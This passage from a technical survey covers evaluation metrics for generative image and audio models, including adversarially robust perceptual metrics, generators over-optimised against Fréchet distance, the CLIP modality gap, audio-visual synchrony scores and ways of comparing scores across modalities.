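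Another defence is adversarial training, in which the metric learns from attacked images. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) refitted the channel weights of LPIPS this way. At each step, a program searched for the small change to one candidate that most increased the metric's error, and the weights were then adjusted using the changed image. Averaged over the six BAPPS sets, an attack on one candidate lowered agreement with people from 69.8% to 59.9% for ordinary LPIPS, and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. The training reduced agreement on unattacked images by only 0.6 points, but its protection is partial, and an attack stronger than those used in training might remove it.

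*LipSim* replaces this trial and error with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built an encoder f whose output can never move farther than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The encoder is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing an image by δ moves its embedding by at most ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. It was trained to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, then fitted to the human choices in NIGHTS.

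The bound makes it possible to certify a forced choice. All embeddings have length 1, so altering the reference by δ can change the gap between its two cosine distances by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between the candidates' embeddings. The choice is therefore safe against any change to the reference smaller than

R = (distance to farther candidate − distance to closer candidate) / ‖f(farther) − f(closer)‖

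If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.10 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.5 apart, R is 0.4. This allowance is small. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 102 levels out of 255 uses all of it, and so does changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by a quarter of a level.

The next table shows how often three metrics matched people's choices on NIGHTS after an attack on the reference, for different limits on ‖δ‖. A limit of 3 allows an average change of about 2 levels per colour value in an image of that size.

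| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DINO, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

LipSim resists attack far better, but its ordinary agreement is more than ten points lower, level with DISTS (86.0%), which was not fitted to NIGHTS. With ‖δ‖ up to 0.42, LipSim matched people and had a certificate on only 11.2% of the questions, although under an actual attack with a limit of 0.5 it still matched them on 82.9%. Its true worst case lies between these results, because an attack can miss the most damaging change and a certificate can be too cautious. Training LipSim with a wider margin between the two distances raised the certified share to 23.5% but lowered ordinary agreement to 82.9%.

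A certificate does not show that the metric's choice was right, and it does not cover a one-pixel shift of the whole image, which is usually a large change by this measure. It limits only how much the embedding can change when the image changes, so an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy the bound. LipSim's guarantee therefore does not stop two very different images from getting nearly the same embedding, and optimisation exploits this weakness.

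### Paired metrics as training targets

*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) first tests 17 metrics by using each one to reconstruct a photograph. The test starts from random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy and adjusts the pixels to minimise the distance from the original under that metric. The score always improved substantially. MS-SSIM, NLPD, DISTS and a variant of MSE recovered the original. Many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting one, because these metrics give many different images the same description.

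The main experiment used 11 metrics to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. Each network was first trained to minimise the average absolute pixel error, then trained further on its assigned metric. Different metrics left different artefacts, as the table shows. Two of the metrics, MAD and VIF, are older. MAD is based on a model of human vision, and VIF estimates how much of the original's information survives.

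| Training target | Artefact | Explanation offered by Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | The network outputs something like an average of the possible originals |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing, or false ripples | These metrics rely heavily on how steeply brightness changes |
| MAD | White dots | Its statistics describe too little of the structure of natural images |
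| VIF | Exaggerated contrast | It adjusts for the variation in the original but not in the output |
| LPIPS, DISTS | Noise left in smooth areas | The remaining noise resembles texture |

Twenty-five people then made forced choices between the results, with the original in view. Absolute pixel error and MS-SSIM were best for removing noise, and DISTS and LPIPS were best for the other three tasks. MS-SSIM was never significantly better than absolute pixel error, although it predicts ratings in the standard databases far better. Several other metrics that predict those ratings well did worse than absolute pixel error as training targets.

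The experiment also shows why a metric is a poor way to evaluate networks trained on it. Of the 44 networks, 43 had the best score for their task on the metric used to train them. The correlation between VSI's ranking of the 11 networks for a task and people's ranking was never above 0.17, although VSI has one of the highest average correlations with human judgement on the older databases. LPIPS reached between 0.71 and 0.86, so some metrics stay informative even on images from networks trained on other metrics.

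### Training generators to lower a Fréchet distance

For years, developers lowered FID only indirectly, by keeping whichever model or setting scored best. Using it as a training loss seemed impractical, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can handle perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, gets around this by keeping a running average of the mean and covariance over many recent steps. It computes the Fréchet distance from that average and adjusts the generator using only the 1,024 images of the current step.

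They applied it to pMF-B, a generator that makes an image in a single step. The first column of figures below is FID. The other two give Yang and colleagues' ratio, on which real photographs score 1. The second column is the ratio for CLIP, which no version used in training, and the third is the average over all six encoders.

| Encoders used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
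| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | 6.42 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and masked autoencoder | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training the generator on Inception alone cut its FID to less than half that of real photographs but hardly changed the CLIP distance. Yang and colleagues judged that the resulting images looked better than the original generator's, but that versions trained on newer encoders produced more convincing objects even though their FID was much worse.

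People's preferences agreed with the score in the one comparison that Yang and colleagues put to a vote. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on grids of nine images, and they preferred the generators trained on all three encoders to the original versions in each of three generator families. They did not judge any generator trained on Inception alone, so the claim that the lowest FID does not give the best images rests on the researchers' own visual inspection. Voters chose the grid with higher fidelity, so the votes are weak evidence about variety. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes several apparent contradictions in earlier image and video results to treating the Fréchet distance as a measure of single-image quality.

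Under harder optimisation, the scores stop tracking image quality. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate 100-fold and trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores. Its Inception Score rose from 255 to 660 and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the average ratio rose to 50.7.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* and give a simpler example. They left the generator pMF-B unchanged and added the same noise pattern, chosen to minimise FID, to all its images. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56 even though the noise was clearly visible. The same problem appeared gradually when they trained another generator on Inception. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

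Their remedy is an extra encoder that learns to increase the Fréchet distance while the generator learns to reduce it, so the encoder keeps finding differences that the fixed encoders miss. They rescale its embeddings by the spread of the real images, because otherwise it could inflate the distance just by making all its numbers larger. Compared with FD-loss, the method reduced the average ratio on three encoders outside the training set by 41% for one generator, but only by about 6% for another. The main evidence for better images is again sample pictures and encoder scores, with no human vote.

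*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) extends the approach to medical images, where invented detail could do more harm than in pictures of animals. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies it to the decoder, the part of some generators that turns a compressed code into pixels.

### Evaluating an optimised model

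The evaluation metric should not have been used in training, and preferably not in choosing among finished models either, because selection is a mild form of optimisation. If 100 versions of a generator are equally good, and their measured FIDs differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the one with the best score will appear about 0.25 better than it really is.

The choice of held-out metric can change which method looks better. Gao and colleagues tried two other ways to stop Fréchet hacking. Adding a network that judges whether small patches look real improved FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the average ratio on the held-out encoders from 8.45 to 8.90. A method with a different learned critic worsened FID to 1.77 but improved the held-out ratio to 6.75.

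A held-out encoder is also a weaker check if it was trained similarly to an encoder in the loss. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training the generator with SigLIP 2 in the loss improved the CLIP ratio more than training with any other single encoder, perhaps because CLIP and SigLIP 2 both learned from captioned images. DINOv2 learned without captions, so it would be a more independent check on that generator.

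People should then compare the new outputs with those of the model before optimisation, with the reference in view if there is one. The metric's earlier agreement with people cannot replace this comparison, because it was measured on images that nobody had optimised for that metric. Including real photographs among the options also shows how far the improved model still falls short of them, as it did in Yang and colleagues' vote.

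## Comparing images with sound, and scores across the two

The metrics described so far compare images with images or sounds with sounds, but evaluators sometimes need to compare across the two. Someone adding sound to a silent video wants to know whether a bark suits the dog on the screen, which requires a distance between a picture and a sound. Someone who runs both an image generator and a music generator may want to know which one is better, and that requires a common scale for metrics computed on different data. Shared encoders provide a rough distance between a picture and a sound, but they do not provide a common scale.

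### Shared encoders

A shared encoder is a set of networks, one for each kind of data, that place their embeddings in the same space. CLIP, which does this for images and text, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Each training step takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and raises the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs relative to the N² − N mismatched ones. For a picture with embedding xᵢ and captions with embeddings yⱼ, the loss is

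−log( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) )

A second loss of the same form trains CLIP to pick the right picture for each caption. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in score count, and its final value in CLIP is 0.01. If the right caption scores 0.25 and the only wrong one scores 0.20, the right caption gets a probability of 99.3%, which is e⁵ ≈ 148 times that of the wrong one. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would give the same loss, because a constant added to every score cancels out. Training therefore teaches CLIP which caption fits a picture best, but it does not give a similarity of 0.25 a fixed meaning.

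CLAP applies the same kind of training to recordings and text descriptions. Neither CLIP nor CLAP can compare a picture with a sound, but ImageBind, from Meta, can. It covers images, text, audio, depth maps, heat images and motion-sensor readings, and its training pairs each of the other kinds with images only. The audio encoder learns by matching video soundtracks with frames. No training step compares a sound with a text, so any closeness between the two comes indirectly, through images. A recording of thunder and the word "thunder" end up near each other because both are near pictures of storms. This indirect link is less reliable when the picture, sound and words have different subjects. If a video of a dog in a garden has birdsong on its soundtrack, training moves the birdsong closer to a picture that most people would caption "a dog".

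### CLIPScore and the CLAP score

CLIPScore rates how well a picture and a text match. It multiplies their cosine similarity by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero. Some papers multiply by 100 instead, or report the plain cosine, so 0.625, 25 and 0.25 can all describe the same pair.

The typical score also depends on the model. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) report an average similarity between pictures and their own captions of about 0.22 for a standard pre-trained CLIP, and 0.42 for a CLIP they trained themselves, on pictures from the same collection. A score of 0.3 would therefore be above average for the first model and well below average for the second.

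The CLAP score is the cosine similarity between a generated clip and its description, and it agrees only weakly with listeners. *Human-CLAP* (2025) compared it with human ratings of 2,405 pairs of clips and texts, and found Spearman correlations of 0.280 and 0.278 for two versions of CLAP. *RELATE* (2025) trained a model on people's ratings of how well a sound fits a text. The model's predictions were closer to the ratings than the scores from either version of CLAP. It also ranked clips better than CLAP in every category of sound except animals and ambiguous sources, with an especially large lead on music. The model had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of rating it was tested on. Both results concern single clips, so scores averaged over a system's clips may agree better with people.

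### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP places pictures and captions in two separate regions of the shared space. On 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, the average picture embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. They called this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

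Suppose, as a simplification, that the gap lies along a single axis, with every picture at +0.41 and every caption at −0.41. This axis adds 0.41² = 0.168 to the cosine similarity of two pictures and subtracts 0.168 from that of a picture and a caption. The other axes hold the remaining 0.832 of each embedding's squared length, so a similarity of 0.5 on those axes contributes 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416.

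| Pair | Similarity on the other axes | Contribution of the other axes | Contribution of the gap axis | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture and its own caption | 0.5 | 0.416 | −0.168 | 0.25 |
| Two unrelated pictures | 0.2 | 0.166 | +0.168 | 0.33 |

A search through a mixture of pictures and captions would rank the unrelated picture above the right caption. To rank higher, the caption would need a similarity above 0.60 on the other axes, and even a perfect match on them would only bring its total to 0.66. The ranking of captions for one picture is unaffected, because each caption loses the same 0.168. Two CLIPScores from the same model are therefore more directly comparable than a CLIPScore and an image-to-image similarity. Picture–sound and sound–sound similarities in ImageBind probably aren't directly comparable either, because ImageBind also uses separate encoders and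 this kind of loss.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The first is present before training. An untrained network maps all its outputs into a narrow cone, and pairs of embeddings from a randomly initialised image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start with different cones.

The second cause is the loss. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and caption embeddings towards each other, the loss rose from its minimum at the original distance of 0.82. They also trained two versions of CLIP from scratch on COCO. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other, they first rotated the caption embeddings to lie over the image embeddings, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The effect depends on the temperature, as fine-tuning at 0.1 or 1 greatly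 reduced the gap or closed it.

### Distances between two images in CLIP

Evaluators of subject-driven generation often use CLIP to compare two pictures, although its training loss only compares pictures with captions. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this leaves picture-to-picture similarities poorly calibrated. Suppose two photographs each have a similarity of 0.25 with the caption "a dog", which is an angle of about 75.5 degrees. Their embeddings could be identical, or they could lie on opposite sides of the caption, about 151 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.875. In practice, other captions narrow this range because each photograph must also stay away from the wrong ones, but no part of the loss requires similar-looking pictures to be close.

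To test this, Mistretta and colleagues ran image searches on 15 collections of birds, cars, landmarks and other subjects. The ordinary method compares the query picture's embedding with those of the pictures in the collection. Their alternative replaces the query picture with text. They adjust an invented "word" until the text encoder's embedding of "a photo of" plus that word is as close as possible to the picture's embedding. The search then compares text with pictures, as CLIP was trained to do.

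The stand-in raised mean average precision, which is higher when the correct pictures come earlier in the results, from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model, from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one, and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP, a similar encoder with a different loss. The program computes the stand-in from the picture's embedding alone, so the stand-in cannot contain extra information about the picture, and the gain must come from the change in the kind of comparison. The opposite test supports this. When the small CLIP model sorted pictures by matching them with category names, replacing the pictures with the same stand-ins lowered its accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%.

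A gain of two or three points is modest, and the method runs a separate optimisation for every query, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a metric. Fitting CLIP to people's choices, as in the DreamSim experiments, gave a larger gain.

### What closing the gap fixes

Mistretta and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 1, which closes the modality gap. Over five collections, comparing pictures directly then gave a precision of 27.0, against 24.2 with the text stand-in, so the problem with picture-to-picture distances had shrunk. But both scores were lower than with the same fine-tuning at the usual temperature of 0.01, which gave 39.3 for the direct comparison and 40.2 for the stand-in.

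SLIP, a variant of CLIP, keeps the usual loss and adds a term that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. With SLIP, the two search methods did about equally well (35.1 and 35.3 for the smaller model). Adding a loss that compares images with images therefore seems a better remedy than raising the temperature.

Other methods narrow the gap without reducing accuracy. Eslami and de Melo encoded pictures and text with a mostly shared network, and added a loss that pushes pictures apart when their captions differ in meaning. They trained three models from scratch on the same 12 million captioned pictures. The average similarity between COCO photographs and their captions was 0.47 for ordinary CLIP, 0.62 with the shared network and 0.67 with the extra loss as well. The full method also raised classification accuracy from 28.1% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.4%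 to 32.8% on ImageNet. Sharing the network without the extra loss lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 26.4%.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, instead split the embeddings of existing models into many features, some of which respond to both pictures and text and others to only one. The features that respond to only one account for the whole gap, and removing them closes it without harming performance. Earlier attempts mostly shifted the average picture and text embeddings together, which made the models worse at matching pictures with text.

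A gap of zero may not be the best target. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%.

Closing the gap removes a constant offset from the scores. In the worked example, the right caption would then score 0.5 and the unrelated picture 0.2, which is the right order. Caption scores and picture scores would still not share a scale, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. A perfect caption might score 0.5 while a second photograph of the same scene scores 0.9.

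### Scores for sound and video

Automatic scores for pictures and sound matter most in video-to-audio generation, where a model adds a soundtrack to a silent video. The original soundtrack is only one of many good answers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VidAudio-Bench*, give the example of a beach scene, which suits either the sound of waves or relaxing music. Evaluators therefore often score the new sound against the video itself, using one or more of these measures:

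- The ImageBind score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the video and the sound. *LiveAudio* (2026) describes a common version that takes four frames from the first eight seconds of video.
- JavisScore computes ImageBind similarity in short overlapping windows. Versions differ. One averages the 40% of windows with the lowest similarity, while the formula in *JavisDiT++* (2026) averages the highest frame similarities within each window.
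- AV-Align finds the moments when motion in the video peaks and the moments when sounds begin, then divides the number of matches by the number of distinct moments. If motion peaks at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and sounds begin at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.
- DeSync uses Synchformer, a network that estimates how far a soundtrack is ahead of or behind the picture. It chooses among 21 offsets from −2 to +2 seconds in steps of 0.2. In the version that *LiveAudio* describes, it does so for the first and last 4.8 seconds of an eight-second clip. The score is the average size of the offset, so lower is better.

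An average DeSync of 0.4 seconds could mean that every clip is off by 0.4 seconds, or that four clips in five are perfectly in sync and the rest are off by 2 seconds. The score also doesn't measure quality. *Salt++* (2026) warns that a nearly motionless video can get a good DeSync because it contains little movement for the sound to match.

In *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) tested all four scores on 75 real clips with well-synchronised sound. They damaged the soundtracks in four ways, each at increasing strength, and checked whether the scores got steadily worse. The table gives Kendall's coefficient, where 1 means a score fell at every step. The last column gives each score's agreement with PEAVS, a network trained on 120,000 human ratings of synchrony, on the undamaged clips.

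| Score | Sound shifted in time | Speed changed | Fragments shuffled | Parts muted | Agreement with PEAVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Align | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| ImageBind | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| JavisScore | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeSync | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

DeSync is by far the best at detecting a time shift between sound and video, which is the task its underlying model, Synchformer, was trained on. ImageBind's score hardly changes, because a dog's bark still matches the video when it comes late. The mismatched examples in ImageBind's training were entire soundtracks from other videos, so training did not require it to learn timing. AV-Align did worst overall, and its original software gave much the same result as Sharma and Tapadiya's own version.

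The PEAVS column is weaker evidence. With 75 clips, coefficients for unrelated rankings would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so DeSync's 0.07 could be chance and its difference from 0.20 is uncertain. All 75 clips were already well synchronised, which leaves little difference to rank. PEAVS also only predicts human ratings, with a reported correlation of 0.79, and Sharma and Tapadiya say that it may share biases with the embedding-based scores. Combining the four scores did not help, since the best combination reached 0.12 on clips not used to fit it.

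Sharma and Tapadiya also generated sound for 45 videos with three versions of a model called MMAudio. When they repeatedly resampled the videos, the ranking of the two most similar versions reversed 8% of the time with DeSync and 33% to 35% of the time with the other three scores. DeSync is therefore more consistent, but it may not be an independent measure here, because the same network, Synchformer, is used both to guide MMAudio and to score its output. Viertola, Iashin and Rahtu (2025) explain in *Video Object Segmentation-aware Audio Generation* that MMAudio receives Synchformer's features of the video as one of its inputs.

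The same problem can arise when an encoder selects the test data. In *Controlla*, Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath (2026) filtered their collection of faces, texts and voices with encoders related to CLIP and ImageBind, so they used CLIP and ImageBind similarity only as side checks. They based their main claims on other measures, including human preferences.

### Agreement with viewers

Li, Gururani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation*, had people compare two generated soundtracks for the same video and choose the better one. Raters considered synchrony, physical plausibility and whether the soundtrack contained sounds that did not belong. The test covered five models and 40 videos of everyday actions, such as tapping and clapping. Li and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings and correlated them with automatic scores.

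Spearman's correlation was 0.7 for DeSync, 0.5 for the ImageBind score and 0.2 for the CLAP score. For the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), it was between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the encoder. These figures are imprecise because there were only five models. A random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and the top two models were only six Elo points apart, so each would be expected to win about half of their direct comparisons.

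A simpler measure from the same study reached 0.9. The team marked by hand when each tap or clap happened, then computed the share of these events that had a sound at the right time in the generated soundtrack. In a test of all 185 videos, the original recordings scored 97% and the best model scored 69%. The measure only works for sounds with a sharp beginning, and somebody has to mark the events. The team that reported its advantage also created it.

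The study also shows why one score for fit is not enough. Adding a text caption to the model's input usually improved the ImageBind score on a standard collection of online videos, but it made DeSync worse for all five models. The captions apparently helped the models generate the right kind of sound but made its timing less accurate.

Viertola and colleagues built SAGANet, an extension of MMAudio that generates the sound of one chosen instrument in a video showing several. They asked 21 people to rate eight videos from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5.

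| System | People: right sound | ImageBind score (× 100) | People: right timing | DeSync (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio | 2.30 | 35.9 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| SAGANet | 4.27 | 39.6 | 3.88 | 0.44 |
| SAGANet, fine-tuned | 4.47 | 41.5 | 3.77 | 0.30 |

Both scores show the large gap between MMAudio and the other two systems. The fine-tuned version of SAGANet had a better DeSync score than the ordinary one, but people rated its timing 0.11 lower. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 168 ratings per system and a standard deviation of about 1.2. FAD with VGGish embeddings agreed less well with people's ratings. It gave MMAudio a better score than the fine-tuned version (13.3 against 19.4, where lower is better), although people rated MMAudio lowest for audio quality.

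Some benchmarks report higher agreement with human judgement when they average results for each model. In *AVBench* (2026), four experts compared videos with sound made from the same prompt. The share of comparisons each model won had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with its score from SyncNet, a network that checks speech against lip movements. *VABench* (2025) reports that its scores agree strongly with the ratings of six professional evaluators, but that test covered only three systems, and a random ranking of three would match the evaluators' ranking one time in six.

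### Why LPIPS and FAD share no unit

None of these scores can show whether an image model is better than an audio model. Suppose the image model has an LPIPS of 0.2 and the audio model has a FAD of 2. The LPIPS value comes from scaled network activations, while the FAD is in squared units of whatever embedding the evaluator chose. Doubling every number in the audio embeddings would raise the FAD from 2 to 8 without changing the audio. FAD also has a sample-size bias that average LPIPS does not have.

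A perfect copy scores 0 on both metrics. Dividing each score by the score of held-out real examples, as Yang and colleagues do for images, adds a second shared point at 1, where generated output scores the same as the held-out examples. The ratios still have no common unit, because an image ratio of 3 and an audio ratio of 3 come from different encoders, and the ratio for a single image generator already varied widely with the encoder. Converting scores to ranks within a results table also fails, because the best of five poor models gets the same rank as the best of five good ones.

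### Just noticeable differences as a unit

Human perception could provide a unit that does not depend on the encoder. If evaluators expressed distances in just noticeable differences (JNDs), a distance of 4 JNDs from the reference would mean the same for a picture and a sound. The studies behind LPIPS and DPAM both collected data that could be used for this, by asking people whether two items were the same.

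Dividing a metric's score by its threshold is not enough to count just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Suppose people start to notice a change when LPIPS reaches 0.05. An LPIPS of 0.2 is four times the threshold, but because LPIPS adds up squared differences, the activations differ by only twice as much as at the threshold. To count JNDs, an evaluator would need a chain of pictures from the reference to the output, each just noticeably different from the one before.

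This procedure assumes that small steps add up to large differences, and that the number of steps is the same whether the chain passes through blur or noise. It also assumes that a step in a picture matters as much as a step in a sound, which no threshold test can establish. The size of a step also depends on viewing and listening conditions. The LPIPS study showed each patch for one second. People would notice more with a longer look, and listeners notice more with good headphones than with a phone speaker. JNDs cannot convert scores from set comparisons such as FAD, because there is no pair of items to build a chain between.

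JNDs are more useful as a tolerance for one property at a time. Li and colleagues use them this way to check whether repeated identical hits in a video produce sounds that match in properties such as pitch.

### Conformal calibration

Calibration converts the scores of different encoders to a common scale using examples with known answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Any2Any*, needed this to search collections in which some items lack a picture, a text or a laser scan. In their data, a similarity of 0.5 was at the 55th percentile for pairs of laser scans but at the bottom of the range for pairs of texts. Their method is a form of conformal prediction:

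1. Collect pairs for which the right answer is known, and label each pair 1 for a correct match or 0 for a wrong one.
2. Rescale the encoder's scores for these pairs to run from 0 to 1, and record each pair's error, which is the difference between its rescaled score and its label.
3. Rescale the score of a new pair in the same way, and find the highest confidence level at which the errors on the known pairs rule out a wrong match but not a correct one.

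Suppose ten known pairs have errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and a new pair has a rescaled score of 0.6. The confidence is 9/11, or 82%, because nine of the errors are below 0.6 and the formula divides by one more than the number of known pairs. An evaluator can compare this confidence with one from another encoder. The right item was among the first five results in 35% of the searches on a driving dataset, about the same as for baseline methods with no missing data.

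To compare an image model with an audio model, the label would have to change from "correct match" to something like "people accept this output". The method assumes that new outputs come from the same distribution as the known examples. Using a new generator, or training one to improve the score, breaks this assumption. The known examples must also be comparable across images and audio. If the known pictures come from recent generators and the known sounds from old ones, a score of 82% for a picture is not equivalent to 82% for a sound.

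The 82% is also not the probability that this output is acceptable. Conformal prediction guarantees, on average over new pairs, an error rate that the evaluator chose in advance, but this procedure chooses the rate after seeing the score. The figure also depends on the mix of good and bad examples in the calibration set.

### Preference rates against real examples

An evaluator can also compare an image model and an audio model without the metrics, by asking people to choose the better of a generated picture and a real photograph, or of a generated clip and a real recording. In both tests, 50% means that people like generated and real examples equally. If people choose the image model's output 40% of the time and the audio model's 25% of the time, the image model is about 70 Elo points below real photographs and the audio model is about 190 points below real recordings.

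The comparison assumes that the real examples are equally good, because a weak reference set raises the rate. It also assumes that the subject matter is equally demanding. People judge faces very strictly, so an image model tested on faces could look worse than an audio model tested on rain, and the order might reverse with landscapes and speech.

Careless answers push the rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the participants choose at random, a model whose output attentive participants prefer 10% of the time appears to score 18%. The audio model benefits if its listeners are less attentive or have worse equipment, so both tests need check questions with obvious answers. Both tests also need to use the same question, because people may prefer a polished picture that they can easily tell is generated. Neither test measures the variety of a model's outputs if people judge one output at a time.

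Video allows a more controlled version of this test, because the same people can judge picture and sound in the same clip. The evaluator makes two versions of a real clip, one with the original picture and a generated soundtrack, and one with the original soundtrack and a picture that a model has restored from a damaged copy. Viewers compare each version with the untouched clip. If they choose the version with generated sound 30% of the time and the one with the restored picture 45% of the time, the sound model degrades these clips more. The restored picture has to keep the original timing, since otherwise the soundtrack would no longer fit it and the poor synchrony would count against the picture model.
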